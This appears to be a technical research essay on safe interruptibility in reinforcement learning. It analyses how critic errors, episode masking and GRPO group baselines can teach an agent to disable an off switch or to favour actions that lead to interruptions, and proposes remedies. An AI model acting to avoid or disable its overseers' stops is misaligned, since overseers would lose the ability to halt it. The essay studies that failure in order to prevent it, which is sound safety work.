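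Changing how the critic is trained takes less compute. Li and colleagues applied the loss at only three or four widely spaced points in each response. This cut the critic's error by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues also gave the critic the reference answer, which the policy could not see. The critic's predictions then accounted for more of the variation in outcomes and the training reward rose faster, though accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then fell. All these experiments concern ordinary training. Whether better critics also keep a policy from learning to avoid interruptions is still untested.

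If the supervisor always stops the agent at $c$, there is no data on what happens after $c$, and better training cannot supply it. The direct remedy is to exempt a small share of runs from interruption and train the critic on them. With 5% exempt, the error at $c$ shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per sweep, and a critic that starts at zero passes the threshold after 29 sweeps. If training leaves out the stopped arrivals, the first exempt run already gives the critic the target of 9. The program should choose the exempt runs at random before they begin, because if the supervisor spares the runs that look safe, the critic learns only the value of safe runs. This remedy is a proposal, and it is unacceptable where a stop prevents injury or damage, unless the exempt runs take place in a simulator or a sandbox.

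An ensemble, meaning several critics trained from different starting points, could show where the estimates are unreliable, though this too is only a proposal for interruptions. Averaging the critics' values at an interruption is safer than taking the lowest, which makes stops look worse than they are and encourages avoidance. TD3, the algorithm in the locomotion experiments on time limits, takes the lower of two critics' values to guard against overestimation. For language models, an ensemble needs a lot of compute and memory, since each critic is often as large as the policy. Agreement among the critics is also weak evidence that their estimates are right at a state that no run has continued from, because critics that share a pretrained network can all generalize in the same wrong way.

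The program could also give interrupted runs a smaller weight in the policy update when their values are uncertain. In the switch example with $v = 4.5$, a weight of one half on stopped runs changes the gradient from $-0.25$ to $+0.34$, which is enough to preserve the direct route. But if the critic is accurate, the same weight lowers the gradient from $+2$ to $+1.75$, or to $2 - q/2$ in general, so the update is no longer neutral. Nobody appears to have tested such weights on interrupted runs. Zhou and colleagues tested a related idea, giving prompts with more variable returns less weight in the critic's loss. When they combined this with smaller critic batches, none of their three repeated coding runs collapsed, while two of three runs without these changes did.

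Pan and colleagues go further and drop the critic whenever its explained variance is zero or negative, using the batch average as the baseline instead. On Sokoban, this achieved a 60% success rate, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. The method works because a completed run still has its real reward without the critic. When a run is interrupted, that reward is missing, so if the critic is unreliable, the training program has to estimate the reward another way or leave the run out of the policy update.

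## Masking interrupted steps and episodes

Masking a piece of training data means multiplying its term in the loss by zero, so that it has no effect on the weights. Masking doesn't require an estimate of what an interrupted run would have earned, which makes it attractive when the critic is unreliable. A program can mask only the steps on which the supervisor chose the action, or it can mask the whole interrupted episode. Actor-only masking leaves the episode out of the policy update but still counts it in the baseline or the critic's training data. Joint masking leaves it out of those as well.

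### Forced actions

Setting the advantage to zero on the supervisor's steps removes the false credit for actions the agent did not choose, but it does not correct the credit for the agent's own actions before the takeover. In the switch example with a six-step takeover, masking those steps leaves the gradient toward D at $-1$, because the agent chose D at the start and the return for that choice still includes the supervisor's penalties. If the supervisor ends the episode instead, there are no forced actions to mask, and the gradient stays at $-2.5$.

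In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues mask forced actions in a working PPO program. Their simulated drone crosses a 20-metre square that contains up to ten other aircraft. It tracks at most the three nearest, using delayed and noisy data, and can see its destination's location on only 5 of every 45 steps, so it needs memory, which a recurrent network provides. During training, the share of episodes with a takeover rises from zero to one half. In each takeover, one of four scripted supervisors controls the drone for 5 to 20 steps. One of the four is designed to steer away from the destination and toward the nearest aircraft.

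The program computes GAE advantages over the whole flight, using the rewards that the executed actions earned, before it sets the advantage to zero wherever a supervisor was flying. Steps before a takeover therefore still get credit for what happened during and after it. With the paper's settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on a temporal-difference error is multiplied by 0.94 for each step further ahead. The last action before a takeover gets 94% of the error on the supervisor's first step and 29% of the error on the twentieth. The program also leaves the entropy bonus on during takeovers, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, so even the masked steps have some effect on the policy.

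The leftover credit probably does little harm in this study. Takeovers begin at random times, so they aren't tied to particular actions, and their effect on the earlier steps is mostly noise. If a supervisor stepped in whenever the drone flew close to traffic, the effect would become a consistent penalty or bonus for flying close, depending on how well the supervisor flew. Conrad and colleagues tested a supervisor that takes over when another aircraft comes within 2 metres, but only after training.

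The paper's main result, 74% fewer collisions after handback, came from the design of the network, since the drone used for comparison trained with the same takeovers and the same mask. The three new designs receive a flag that shows whether a supervisor overrode the previous action, and the action the policy had proposed. The best of them lowered the rate of collisions after handback from 15% to about 4%, and the share of flights that failed only because of the takeover from 23% to 7%. Every run used the mask, so its contribution is unknown.

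The study does offer a reason to keep interrupted episodes in the data. In one test, the researchers copied the memory of a drone coming out of a takeover into a matching drone that had flown undisturbed. Collisions rose by 4.6%, even though the second drone's position and surroundings were unchanged. Wiping the memory at handback also made collisions more common. A policy has to learn how to resume after a takeover, and it gets no practice if training drops every episode that contains one.

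### Pruning single steps

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, proves when a program may delete interrupted data in value-based learning. It considers several agents learning side by side, where one agent can learn from another's interruptions. In its example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car loses time whenever Adam brakes, so it learns to follow too closely, even though Bob never interrupts it. Adam then can't brake even when there is snow on the road.

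A learning rule is called neutral if its update formula does not depend on the interruption probability $\theta$, and its data do not depend on $\theta$ given the state, all the agents' actions and the current value estimates. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not, because its data include the next action, which can depend on $\theta$. If every agent can observe what all the others did, a neutral rule with enough exploration keeps interruptions from changing what the agents learn from a given step. Interruptions can still make some steps more common, which can tip the agents toward one outcome in a game with several stable ones.

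Agents that see only their own actions fail the test, even with a neutral rule. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1, so it plays 0 only when it is exploring at random and is not interrupted. When the first agent plays 0, the choices then match with probability $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$, where $\epsilon$ is the exploration rate. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is 5% without interruptions and 1% at $\theta = 0.8$. The first agent cannot tell that an interruption forced its partner's choice, so it attributes the lower reward to its own action.

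The remedy is to prune interrupted steps from the data. After every step, each agent receives a signal that shows whether an interruption affected any agent, and if so, the program deletes the step. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining steps have the same transition probabilities as a world without interruptions. Their proof requires that, given the state and the actions, the chance that a step counts as interrupted does not depend on the reward and next state that followed. Their model guarantees this because the decision to interrupt comes before the agents act. They warn that other ways of pruning can bias learning. For example, if a program deletes every step that leads to a particular state, the agents learn that the state is unreachable.

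The theorem doesn't carry over directly to policy gradients. When a Q-learner loses a step, it loses one update, and its table still holds the value of what comes next, learned from other steps. A policy gradient with full returns has no such table. Deleting only the forced steps leaves their consequences in the returns of earlier steps, as in the drone study. Deleting the whole episode also removes the agent's own choices, and it removes some actions more often than others. In Q-learning, this unequal deletion only slows the learning of some entries, but it can change which action a policy gradient favors, because a policy gradient measures all actions against a shared baseline.

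### Dropping the whole episode

In the switch example, the supervisor stops half the D runs and none of the B runs. If the policy picks each action half the time, dropping the stopped runs leaves one D run, worth 8, for every two B runs, worth 6. The log-probability gradient no longer averages to zero over this sample, so the baseline doesn't cancel. Averaged over the kept runs, the gradient toward D with baseline $b$ is

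$$\tfrac13\cdot 2\,(8-b)\;-\;\tfrac23\cdot 2\,(6-b)\;=\;\tfrac23\,(b-4).$$

Actor-only masking uses the average of all the runs, including the stopped ones, as its baseline. That average is 4.75, so the gradient is $+0.5$. Joint masking uses the average of the kept runs, 6.67, and the gradient is $+1.78$, compared with $+2$ without a supervisor. With no baseline, as in the plainest form of REINFORCE, dropping the stopped runs gives a gradient of $-2.67$, slightly worse than not masking.

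Actor-only masking only partly protects the switch. As the policy picks D more often, the supervisor stops more runs and the baseline falls. When the policy picks D 80% of the time, the baseline is 4 and the gradient is zero. Training settles there, with one run in five still disabling the switch. More frequent stops make this worse. When the policy picks D and B equally often, the gradient turns negative if the supervisor stops more than 56% of the D runs, compared with 22% when nothing is masked.

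Joint masking does better in this example. At even odds its gradient is $2(1-q)/(1-q/2)^2$, where $q$ is the stopping probability. This is positive for every $q$ below 1, and training continues until the policy always picks D. The update still isn't neutral, because the gradient shrinks as stops become more frequent, to 0.66 at $q = 0.9$. If the supervisor stops every D run, masking removes them all, and the agent learns nothing about the choice.

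Zhou and colleagues derive the difference between the two kinds of masking in *EasyPPO*. They study language-model answers that run into a token limit, but the algebra applies to any event that cuts a run short. Treat a whole run $\tau$ as a single action, and let $C$ be the event that the run is completed. Under joint masking the critic sees only completed runs, so it learns their average reward, $V_C = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$. This is a ratio:

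$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]=\frac{\sum_{\tau\in C}\pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{P(C)},\qquad P(C)=\sum_{\tau\in C}\pi_\theta(\tau).$$

The policy's weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The quotient rule, together with the identity $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid C\bigr]-V_C\,\nabla\log P(C).$$

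The same identity shows that $\nabla\log P(C)$ equals the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ over completed runs. Substituting this into the last term gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-V_C)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid C\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the joint-masking update. It raises the average reward of the runs that finish, an objective that does not depend on how many runs finish.

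Actor-only masking replaces $V_C$ with $V$, the average over all runs, which adds a term:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-V)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid C\bigr]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]+(V_C-V)\,\nabla\log P(C).$$

If completed runs earn more than the average run, the extra term pushes the policy toward completing more runs. In the switch example, $V_C - V$ is 1.92 and the derivative of $\log P(C)$ with respect to the probability of D is $-0.67$. Their product, $-1.28$, accounts for the drop from 1.78 to 0.5.

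This term is useful for overlong answers, because a model that ran out of tokens should learn to finish. But when an agent can be switched off, completing more runs means having fewer of them stopped, so the same term rewards the avoidance that masking was meant to prevent. Masking removes every stopped run from the policy update, but the stops still affect the policy through the baseline.

Bootstrapping the critic's targets at the stop would mostly fix this. The baseline would then be 7, its value without a supervisor, and the gradient would be exactly $+2$ when the policy picks D half the time. The exact match is a coincidence. With the same baseline rule, the gradient is 1.16 when the policy picks D 10% of the time and 3.45 when it picks D 90% of the time.

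Zhou and colleagues also bound how far masking can move the gradient. The shift is at most twice the largest contribution of any single run, multiplied by the share of runs dropped. If the supervisor stops 1% of runs, the shift is at most 2% of that largest contribution, so masking very rare stops makes little difference. The bound is on the distance from the unmasked gradient, which is the right reference for overlong answers but is itself biased in the case of an off switch.

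The derivation treats a response as one action, but PPO assigns an advantage to each token. A critic trained on completed responses then compares each token with the completed continuations from that position. Baselines no longer cancel in the masked sample, so a baseline that varies from token to token adds a further term at each one. Zhou and colleagues therefore caution that the token-level update may not equal the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$.

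### What happened with overlong answers

GRPO recipes commonly leave truncated answers out of the policy update, a practice called overlong filtering. To test this in PPO, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 generated coding problems with graded scores and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They ran each of three treatments once.

Without masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Joint masking raised the reward on completed answers, as expected from the derivation, but the share of truncated answers rose toward 1 and the overall reward stayed low. Actor-only masking had the highest overall reward and generally less truncation, though truncation spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

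A second comparison used competition mathematics, the base version of the same model and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Joint masking again led to more truncation and declining scores. Actor-only masking performed about as well as unmasked PPO at first, then collapsed. Its best score on AIME 2024 was 60.7, against 64.1 for unmasked PPO. On the coding benchmark, it had scored higher than unmasked PPO, 13.9 to 12.9. Joint masking therefore failed on both tasks, and the evidence that actor-only masking is better than no masking is mixed.

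These runs tested a token limit, which the policy can reach or avoid by writing more or less. The policy has less direct control over whether an outside supervisor interrupts it. Still, the coding result shows how a policy under joint masking can drift until almost all its runs are cut short, while the reward on the remaining data keeps improving.

### When the supervisor stops the runs that are failing

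The supervisor in the switch example flips a coin, so the D runs that continue are a fair sample of all D runs. Real supervisors usually have a reason to step in. The failing-run example, also hypothetical, is an extreme case. The agent chooses between a risky action, which pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, and a safe action, which always pays 7. The supervisor can tell which runs are about to fail and stops exactly those. A stopped run records 0, which it would have earned anyway. The risky action is worth 5 on average, so the true gradient toward it is $5 - 7 = -2$.

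Joint masking deletes the failures. Every risky run left in the data pays 10, the kept runs average 8, and for a policy that picks each action half the time, the gradient toward the risky action is

$$\tfrac13\cdot 2\,(10-8)\;-\;\tfrac23\cdot 2\,(7-8)\;=\;+2.67.$$

Actor-only masking uses the average of all runs, 6, as its baseline and gives $+1.33$, which also has the wrong sign.

| Treatment at even odds | Switch example (toward D) | Failing-run example (toward the risky action) |
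|---|---|---|
| True gradient without interruptions | +2 | −2 |
| No masking | −2.5 | −2 |
| Forced actions masked | −2.5 | −2 |
| Actor-only masking | +0.5 | +1.33 |
| Joint masking | +1.78 | +2.67 |

The unmasked update is correct in the failing-run example only because the stops cost the agent nothing.

With either form of episode masking, the agent ends training choosing the risky action every time. If it starts with even odds of choosing either action, joint masking raises the average of the kept runs from 8 to 10, while the average over all runs falls from 6 to 5. The share of runs the supervisor stops rises from a quarter to half. The agent has learned to take the action that leads to interruptions, but a log of only the kept runs would show steady improvement.

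The same mechanism might explain why truncation rose so much under joint masking in the coding runs. Indifference to truncation would let its frequency drift in either direction. But if a stuck model keeps writing until it hits the limit, its failures disappear from the data, and training then favors strategies that either succeed or run out of tokens. Testing this conjecture would require letting some truncated answers continue.

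Masking can wrongly favor the risky action even when the supervisor catches only some failures. If the supervisor lets every successful run continue and the risky action is equally likely to succeed or fail, joint masking favors that action once the supervisor catches more than 57% of failures, and actor-only masking does so above 67%.

The two examples differ in whether they meet the independence condition from the pruning theorem, applied to the rest of the run instead of a single step. The condition is that, given the agent's action, the chance of a stop does not depend on what the run would have earned. If this holds for a single choice, the kept runs give each action's true average, and joint masking ranks the actions correctly. Otherwise, the kept runs are a biased sample, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.

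This problem was known when the theory of safe interruptibility appeared. Orseau and Armstrong say in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias, and they cite a short post for an example. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes an agent that chooses between action $b$, worth 1/2, and action $a$, worth 1/3 on average (before one step of discounting). Action $a$ leads to one of two states. The agent is interrupted every time it enters the worse one, and the program deletes the whole episode. Only episodes with the better state remain in the data, so $a$ appears to be worth 2/3. The agent switches to $a$, which also leads to more interruptions. The bias persists if the interruption probability in the worse state is constant and slightly below 1, so that some of those episodes stay in the data.

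The same error affects both agents, though the post's agent learns action values and the failing-run agent follows a policy gradient. Giving more weight to the surviving episodes can sometimes correct it, but Armstrong proves in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* that estimates weighted this way can fail to converge even if every possible episode occurs infinitely often.

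Even interruptions that don't depend on the agent's behavior can bias the sample, because longer runs are more likely to be cut off and may earn different rewards. Suppose a training machine has a 1% chance of crashing at every step. One action leads with equal chance to a 10-step run with a reward of 4 or an 80-step run with a reward of 10, so its expected reward is 7. About 90% of the short runs finish, but only 45% of the long ones do, so the average reward of completed runs is 6.0. Joint masking would therefore make this action look worse than one that always earns 6.5. Adding an accurate critic's value estimate at each crash would avoid this error.

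Some language-model training systems deliberately stop runs that seem to be failing. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour and colleagues (2026) survey methods that save computation by ending responses early, and point out that each method must specify how an unfinished response contributes to learning. One of these methods, ESPO, computes a regret score from the model's outputs during generation and stops when the score crosses a threshold set by the critic. ESPO reached 46.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.4% when the same share of responses was stopped at random, so the regret score helps identify which responses to stop. Its estimated rate of stopping responses that would have succeeded is 2.7%.

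Masking the responses that ESPO stops would recreate the failing-run example almost exactly. ESPO instead treats each one as a failed ending with an explicit reward, so the failure still counts against the choices that led to it. This suits a stopping rule that is nearly always right about failure. But if an operator halted a robot because someone needed the aisle, the same treatment would penalize the robot for work that was going well.

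## Why GRPO has no value to bootstrap from

When a stop is weaker evidence of failure than a stop in ESPO, the program needs an estimate of what the rest of the run would have been worth. GRPO's only value estimate is the average score of a group of runs, which estimates the value of the state where the runs started, not the state where this run stopped.

### What the group mean estimates

For each prompt, GRPO samples $G$ runs with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and gives every step of run $i$ the same advantage:

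$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this formula from REINFORCE. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the return from every step is that reward. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, which is an unbiased estimate of $v(s_0)$, the value of the prompt before the model has written anything. Bootstrapping needs $v(s_T)$, the value of the state in which the supervisor stopped the run, and nothing in the formula estimates it.

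Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO is exact for single-turn answers, which need no bootstrapping, and increasingly biased over many turns. At turn $h$, its advantage estimate differs from the true advantage by

$$\sum_{h'<h} r_{h'} + v(s_h) - v(s_0).$$

Every term here is fixed before the agent acts at turn $h$, so the expression works as a baseline and cancels in the expected gradient. For completed runs, the lack of state values therefore adds noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update. Interruption is more serious because the missing reward comes after the action and depends on it, so it doesn't cancel. The same problem affects single-turn answers that are cut off.

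### A group of eight runs

Suppose GRPO samples eight runs in the switch example, in the proportions expected from a policy that picks each action half the time. Two D runs finish with 8, the supervisor stops two others at $-1$, and four B runs earn 6. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation for now, the advantages are:

| Treatment | Baseline | D, completed | D, stopped | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
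| No repair | 4.75 | +3.25 | −5.75 | +1.25 |
| Actor-only masking | 4.75 | +3.25 | 0 | +1.25 |
| Joint masking | 6.67 | +1.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
| True value supplied | 7 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Without a repair, the four D runs average $-1.25$, and training moves the policy toward disabling the switch. The last row adds the true value of 9 at $c$ to each stopped run. All four D runs then score 8, and the group's advantages are the same as they would be without a supervisor.

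It might seem reasonable to give each stopped run the group mean as its score, on the grounds that the mean is the best available guess. Let $k$ of the $G$ runs finish, with average score $m_C$, and give the others a score $x$. The new group mean is

$$\frac{k\,m_C+(G-k)\,x}{G},$$

which equals $x$ only if $x=m_C$. The stopped runs then have zero advantage, and each completed run has $r_i-m_C$. This is joint masking. In the group of eight, the filled-in score is 6.67.

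When the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the two methods differ only in scale. Filling in the mean adds runs with no deviation, which multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k/G}$ and the advantages by $\sqrt{G/k}$. Averaging the loss over all $G$ runs instead of $k$ multiplies the update by $k/G$, so the net factor is $\sqrt{k/G}$, or 0.87 when six of eight runs finish. If the program fills in the original mean of 4.75 and keeps it as the baseline, the result is actor-only masking.

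Another possibility is to treat the group mean as the value of the remaining steps and add it to the reward so far. A stopped D run then scores $-1$ plus the mean, which works out at 5.33, and the gradient toward D is $+0.67$. The faulty program that bootstraps from the reset observation gives the same figures, because it also uses the value of the start in place of the value of $c$. A language model usually earns nothing before its last token, so this method gives a stopped response exactly the mean, and the result is joint masking again.

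This group does contain the missing number, because two of its runs passed through $c$ and earned 9 afterward. But GRPO records one score per run and doesn't separate the reward earned after $c$. In longer tasks, two runs seldom pass through the same state, and two written solutions almost never share the same half-finished text.

In the failing-run example, a matching group has two risky runs with a reward of 10, two that the supervisor stops at a reward of 0 because they are about to fail, and four safe runs with a reward of 7.

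| Treatment | Baseline | Risky, completed | Risky, stopped | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6 | +4 | −6 | +1 |
| Actor-only masking | 6 | +4 | 0 | +1 |
| Joint masking | 8 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| True value supplied | 6 | +4 | −6 | +1 |

The true value of a stopped run is 0, so the unrepaired group is already correct, and its four risky runs average $-1$. Filling in the group mean credits each failure with 8, more than a safe run earns, so training favors the risky action. GRPO's scores don't distinguish between the two examples, because a low score can come from either a harmful run or a good run that somebody stopped.

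### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by a group's standard deviation never changes the sign of an advantage, but it does change how much each group counts. In the unrepaired switch example, the standard deviation is 3.42, so the stopped runs' advantage shrinks from $-5.75$ to $-1.68$. With the true values supplied, the standard deviation is 1, so the division changes nothing.

This reweighting can change the average direction of training. In a group of two, division turns any difference in score into $+1$ and $-1$, so only the ranking matters. A D run ranks above B if completed and below it if stopped. Training therefore starts to favor the switch-disabling detour once the supervisor stops more than half the D runs, compared with 22% without the division. The division helps here because it removes the effect of how much a stop lowers the score.

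It does the opposite when the runs would otherwise have tied. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, point out that a single success in a group of $n$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, while each failure gets only $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$. The signs reverse when an interruption causes the only failure. If seven runs score 1 and the supervisor stops the eighth, which scores 0, the stopped run gets $-2.65$ and the others get $+0.38$. Without the stop, all eight would have scored 1 and the group would have had no effect on the policy. The size of the loss makes almost no difference. A stop that lowers the score by only 0.01 still produces an advantage of $-2.65$, apart from the effect of the small constant that many programs add to the denominator.

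Many recipes also discard groups whose runs all score the same, since these contribute no gradient. On a task the model has mastered, this filter keeps only the groups in which some runs were interrupted and others weren't. Pu and colleagues give the chance that a group has mixed results as $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance that a run succeeds and $n$ is the group size. If the model fails only when someone interrupts it, which happens in 5% of runs, 34% of groups of eight pass the filter, as do 81% of groups of 32. Pu and colleagues recommend large groups because they are more likely to include rare successes on hard tasks, but on easy tasks they are also more likely to include interruptions.

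Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested division by the group's standard deviation in ordinary mathematics training. Removing it made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all scores in a group agree, but made little difference on hard ones. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch gave better results. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, the lone stopped run gets $-1.75$ instead of $-2.65$, and a stop that lowers the score by 0.01 has almost no effect, but the error keeps the same sign.

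### What critic-free recipes do with unfinished responses

Nearly all the evidence on cut-off runs in GRPO comes from token limits. The simplest treatment is to score a truncated response as wrong, and models learn to hit the limit less often. *PAEC* (2026) trained models with a limit of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of the responses hit the limit at first, and fewer did later. A truncated response could not earn the reward, which the paper describes as an implicit selection pressure against long answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applies the same pressure on purpose. To shorten a model's reasoning, it gives zero reward to any response over a set length.

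If every run hits the limit, the pressure disappears, and so does the rest of the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a first attempt at Countdown, a number puzzle, in which a 256-token limit cut off every response. All the scores matched, so every advantage was zero. With a 1,024-token limit, truncation fell to about 3% and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. A supervisor who stopped every run at the same point would have the same effect on GRPO as the 256-token limit.

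Length penalties make the pressure gradual. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a widely copied variant of GRPO, score answers $+1$ or $-1$ and add a penalty near the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{up to } 16{,}384 \text{ tokens}\\[2pt] -\dfrac{\text{length}-16{,}384}{4{,}096} & \text{from there to } 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & \text{beyond}\end{cases}$$

So a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. *FrogNano* (2026), a recipe for a small coding agent, gives partial credit of 0.5 to a run that solves the task but hits a limit on context, turns or time, and zero to every failed run. This is possible because a test suite can check the code as it stands when the run ends, but there is no such check for a half-written proof.

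Overlong filtering instead masks the loss of truncated responses. Yu and colleagues introduced it because penalizing a response only for its length can punish sound reasoning. This is actor-only masking unless the program also removes the truncated responses' scores from the group mean. On Qwen2.5-32B, filtering raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Raising the upper clipping limit as well brought it to 38%, and then adding the length penalty brought it to 41%. Because the changes were cumulative, the gain from the penalty alone is unknown.

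In later tests, the benefit of filtering depended on the token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared filtering out overlong responses with giving them a negative reward at each stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were too long at first. It helped less at 16,000 tokens and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 it did harm. The model trained with filtering scored 70.2 on AIME 2024 and 45.1 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, while the model trained without it scored 71.4 and 48.0. The model trained without filtering also did better when both could write up to 64,000 tokens in the test.

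Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B and its base version. Filtering helped substantially with an 8,000-token limit but little with a 20,000-token limit. They found that many of the responses truncated at the longer limit were repetitive or failed to end, while the shorter limit cut off more responses in the middle of reasoning.

The two worked examples suggest why. A short limit cuts off many responses that would have succeeded, as the supervisor does in the switch example, so scoring them zero is badly wrong and masking them is better. A long limit mostly cuts off responses that are already failing, as in the failing-run example, so zero is about right and masking hides the failures. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* instead attributes its results to the noise that truncation adds at short limits and the conciseness that a penalty teaches at long ones. Both explanations could be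 true, and continuing a sample of truncated responses to the end would test the first explanation.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) follows this pattern in its recipe for mathematics. Its 8-billion-parameter models train first with a limit of 24,000 tokens, and 30–50% of responses are incomplete at the start. The recipe filters out the incomplete responses, because scoring them zero could punish long reasoning on hard problems and cause a sharp drop in performance. After about 100 steps, the incomplete share falls to around 15%. At 32,000 tokens, where 5–10% of responses are incomplete at the start, the recipe stops filtering and scores incomplete responses zero. Filtering stays off at 40,000 tokens. The paper doesn't compare this schedule with alternatives.

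Nemotron-Cascade and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both use each batch for a single update and drop the penalty for moving away from the original model. This reduces GRPO to REINFORCE with group-normalized scores, so clipping has no effect and the group-of-eight calculations apply directly to these recipes.

Filtering doesn't always help even at modest scale. *VL Norm* (2025) added either filtering or the length penalty to the rest of DAPO and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown. Filtering produced the longest responses and the penalty the shortest, but neither improved performance. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar to the longer responses under joint masking, where truncation rose.

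Some agent recipes separate outside faults from the agent's own failures. Pu and colleagues use joint masking, which drops episodes lost to infrastructure faults before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. They score a timeout that the agent caused as 0. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) excludes the whole group from the policy update if even one run has an unknown reward.

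Excluding whole groups has the same bias as excluding single runs. A group is kept only if all its runs would be, and because runs in a group are independent, the kept runs are biased in the same way as those that joint masking keeps. Excluding groups also discards far more data. In the switch example, a quarter of all runs are stopped, so only $0.75^8$, or 10%, of groups of eight are kept. This hardly matters when unknown rewards are as rare as in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, which records 11 in one training run.

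### When part of a run can go without feedback

Since GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage, a program could also keep an interrupted run and mask only some of its steps. Zhao and colleagues work out when this is harmless. Their theorem concerns failed runs in a group with scores of 0 or 1. Suppose the program keeps the negative advantage up to some time $T$ and removes it afterward, while successful runs keep all their feedback. The expected gradient stays the same, and its variance does not increase, if three conditions hold:

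- The choice of $T$ uses only what has happened up to $T$.
- The remaining conditional credit at $T$ is zero, so that on average the later actions contribute nothing to the gradient.
- The program knows every run's final score and keeps the original token counts in the loss.

In the simplest case, every continuation from $T$ fails, so the failure doesn't depend on which actions the policy chooses after $T$. The log-probability gradients of those actions therefore average to zero, and multiplying them by a fixed negative advantage adds only noise.

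This explains why the unrepaired update is correct in the failing-run example. The supervisor stops only runs that are certain to fail, so the recorded 0 is the true score, and the missing steps would have contributed nothing on average. In the switch example, the remaining credit at $c$ is also zero, since the last step involves no choice. But the recorded score is $-1$ and the true score is 8, which breaks the third condition. The theorem identifies which steps don't need an advantage, but it assumes the advantage is given, so it cannot replace a missing outcome.

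Removing feedback from failed runs can weaken learning even when failure was nearly certain. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which success depends entirely on the last action, which the policy gets right 1% of the time. With a baseline of one half, removing the feedback on that action from failed runs cuts the expected gradient from 0.0099 to 0.00495. The absolute change is small, but it halves the training signal toward the right action.

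Martingale GRPO, the practical method, drops the feedback that follows the last visible error from which the robot did not recover, and does so only in failed runs. Across seven simulated tasks, average success after 40 updates rose from 65.0% with ordinary GRPO to 68.6%. On two of the tasks, a comparison run instead scaled down the penalty on every step of a failed run, keeping the same overall amount of feedback. This produced half of the improvement on one task and about two thirds on the other, so much of the benefit on those tasks came from penalizing failures less, regardless of where the cutoff was.

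### Giving GRPO a value

A team could add a value estimate to GRPO by training a separate network to predict the value of an unfinished run. They could keep the group mean as the baseline and use the network only when someone stops a run. In the switch example, a correct value at $c$ would restore the right advantages.

But this network is a critic, which makes the method an actor-critic with an unusual baseline, so all the conditions on bootstrapping apply. For example, the PPO version of *T2SPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents turn by turn, has a critic and can therefore bootstrap at a truncation.

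*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents a full system for learning from incomplete responses. In long-reasoning training, most of the hardware sits idle while the longest responses finish. T-PPO instead generates 8,000 tokens at a time, updates the policy on the text generated so far, and continues unfinished responses in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens.

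To compute advantages at a cut, T-PPO assumes that one more token would not change the value, so $V(s_l)=V(s_{l-1})$, where $l$ is the number of tokens so far. With no reward before the end and no discounting, the last surprise is

$$\delta_{l-1}=V(s_l)-V(s_{l-1})=0,$$

and earlier tokens get their credit from changes in the critic's value within the response. The program can also leave the newest tokens out of the policy update, because their advantages are the least reliable. The assumption is reasonable for single tokens but not for larger steps. In the switch example, it would give $c$ the value of the start, which is the reset-observation error once more.

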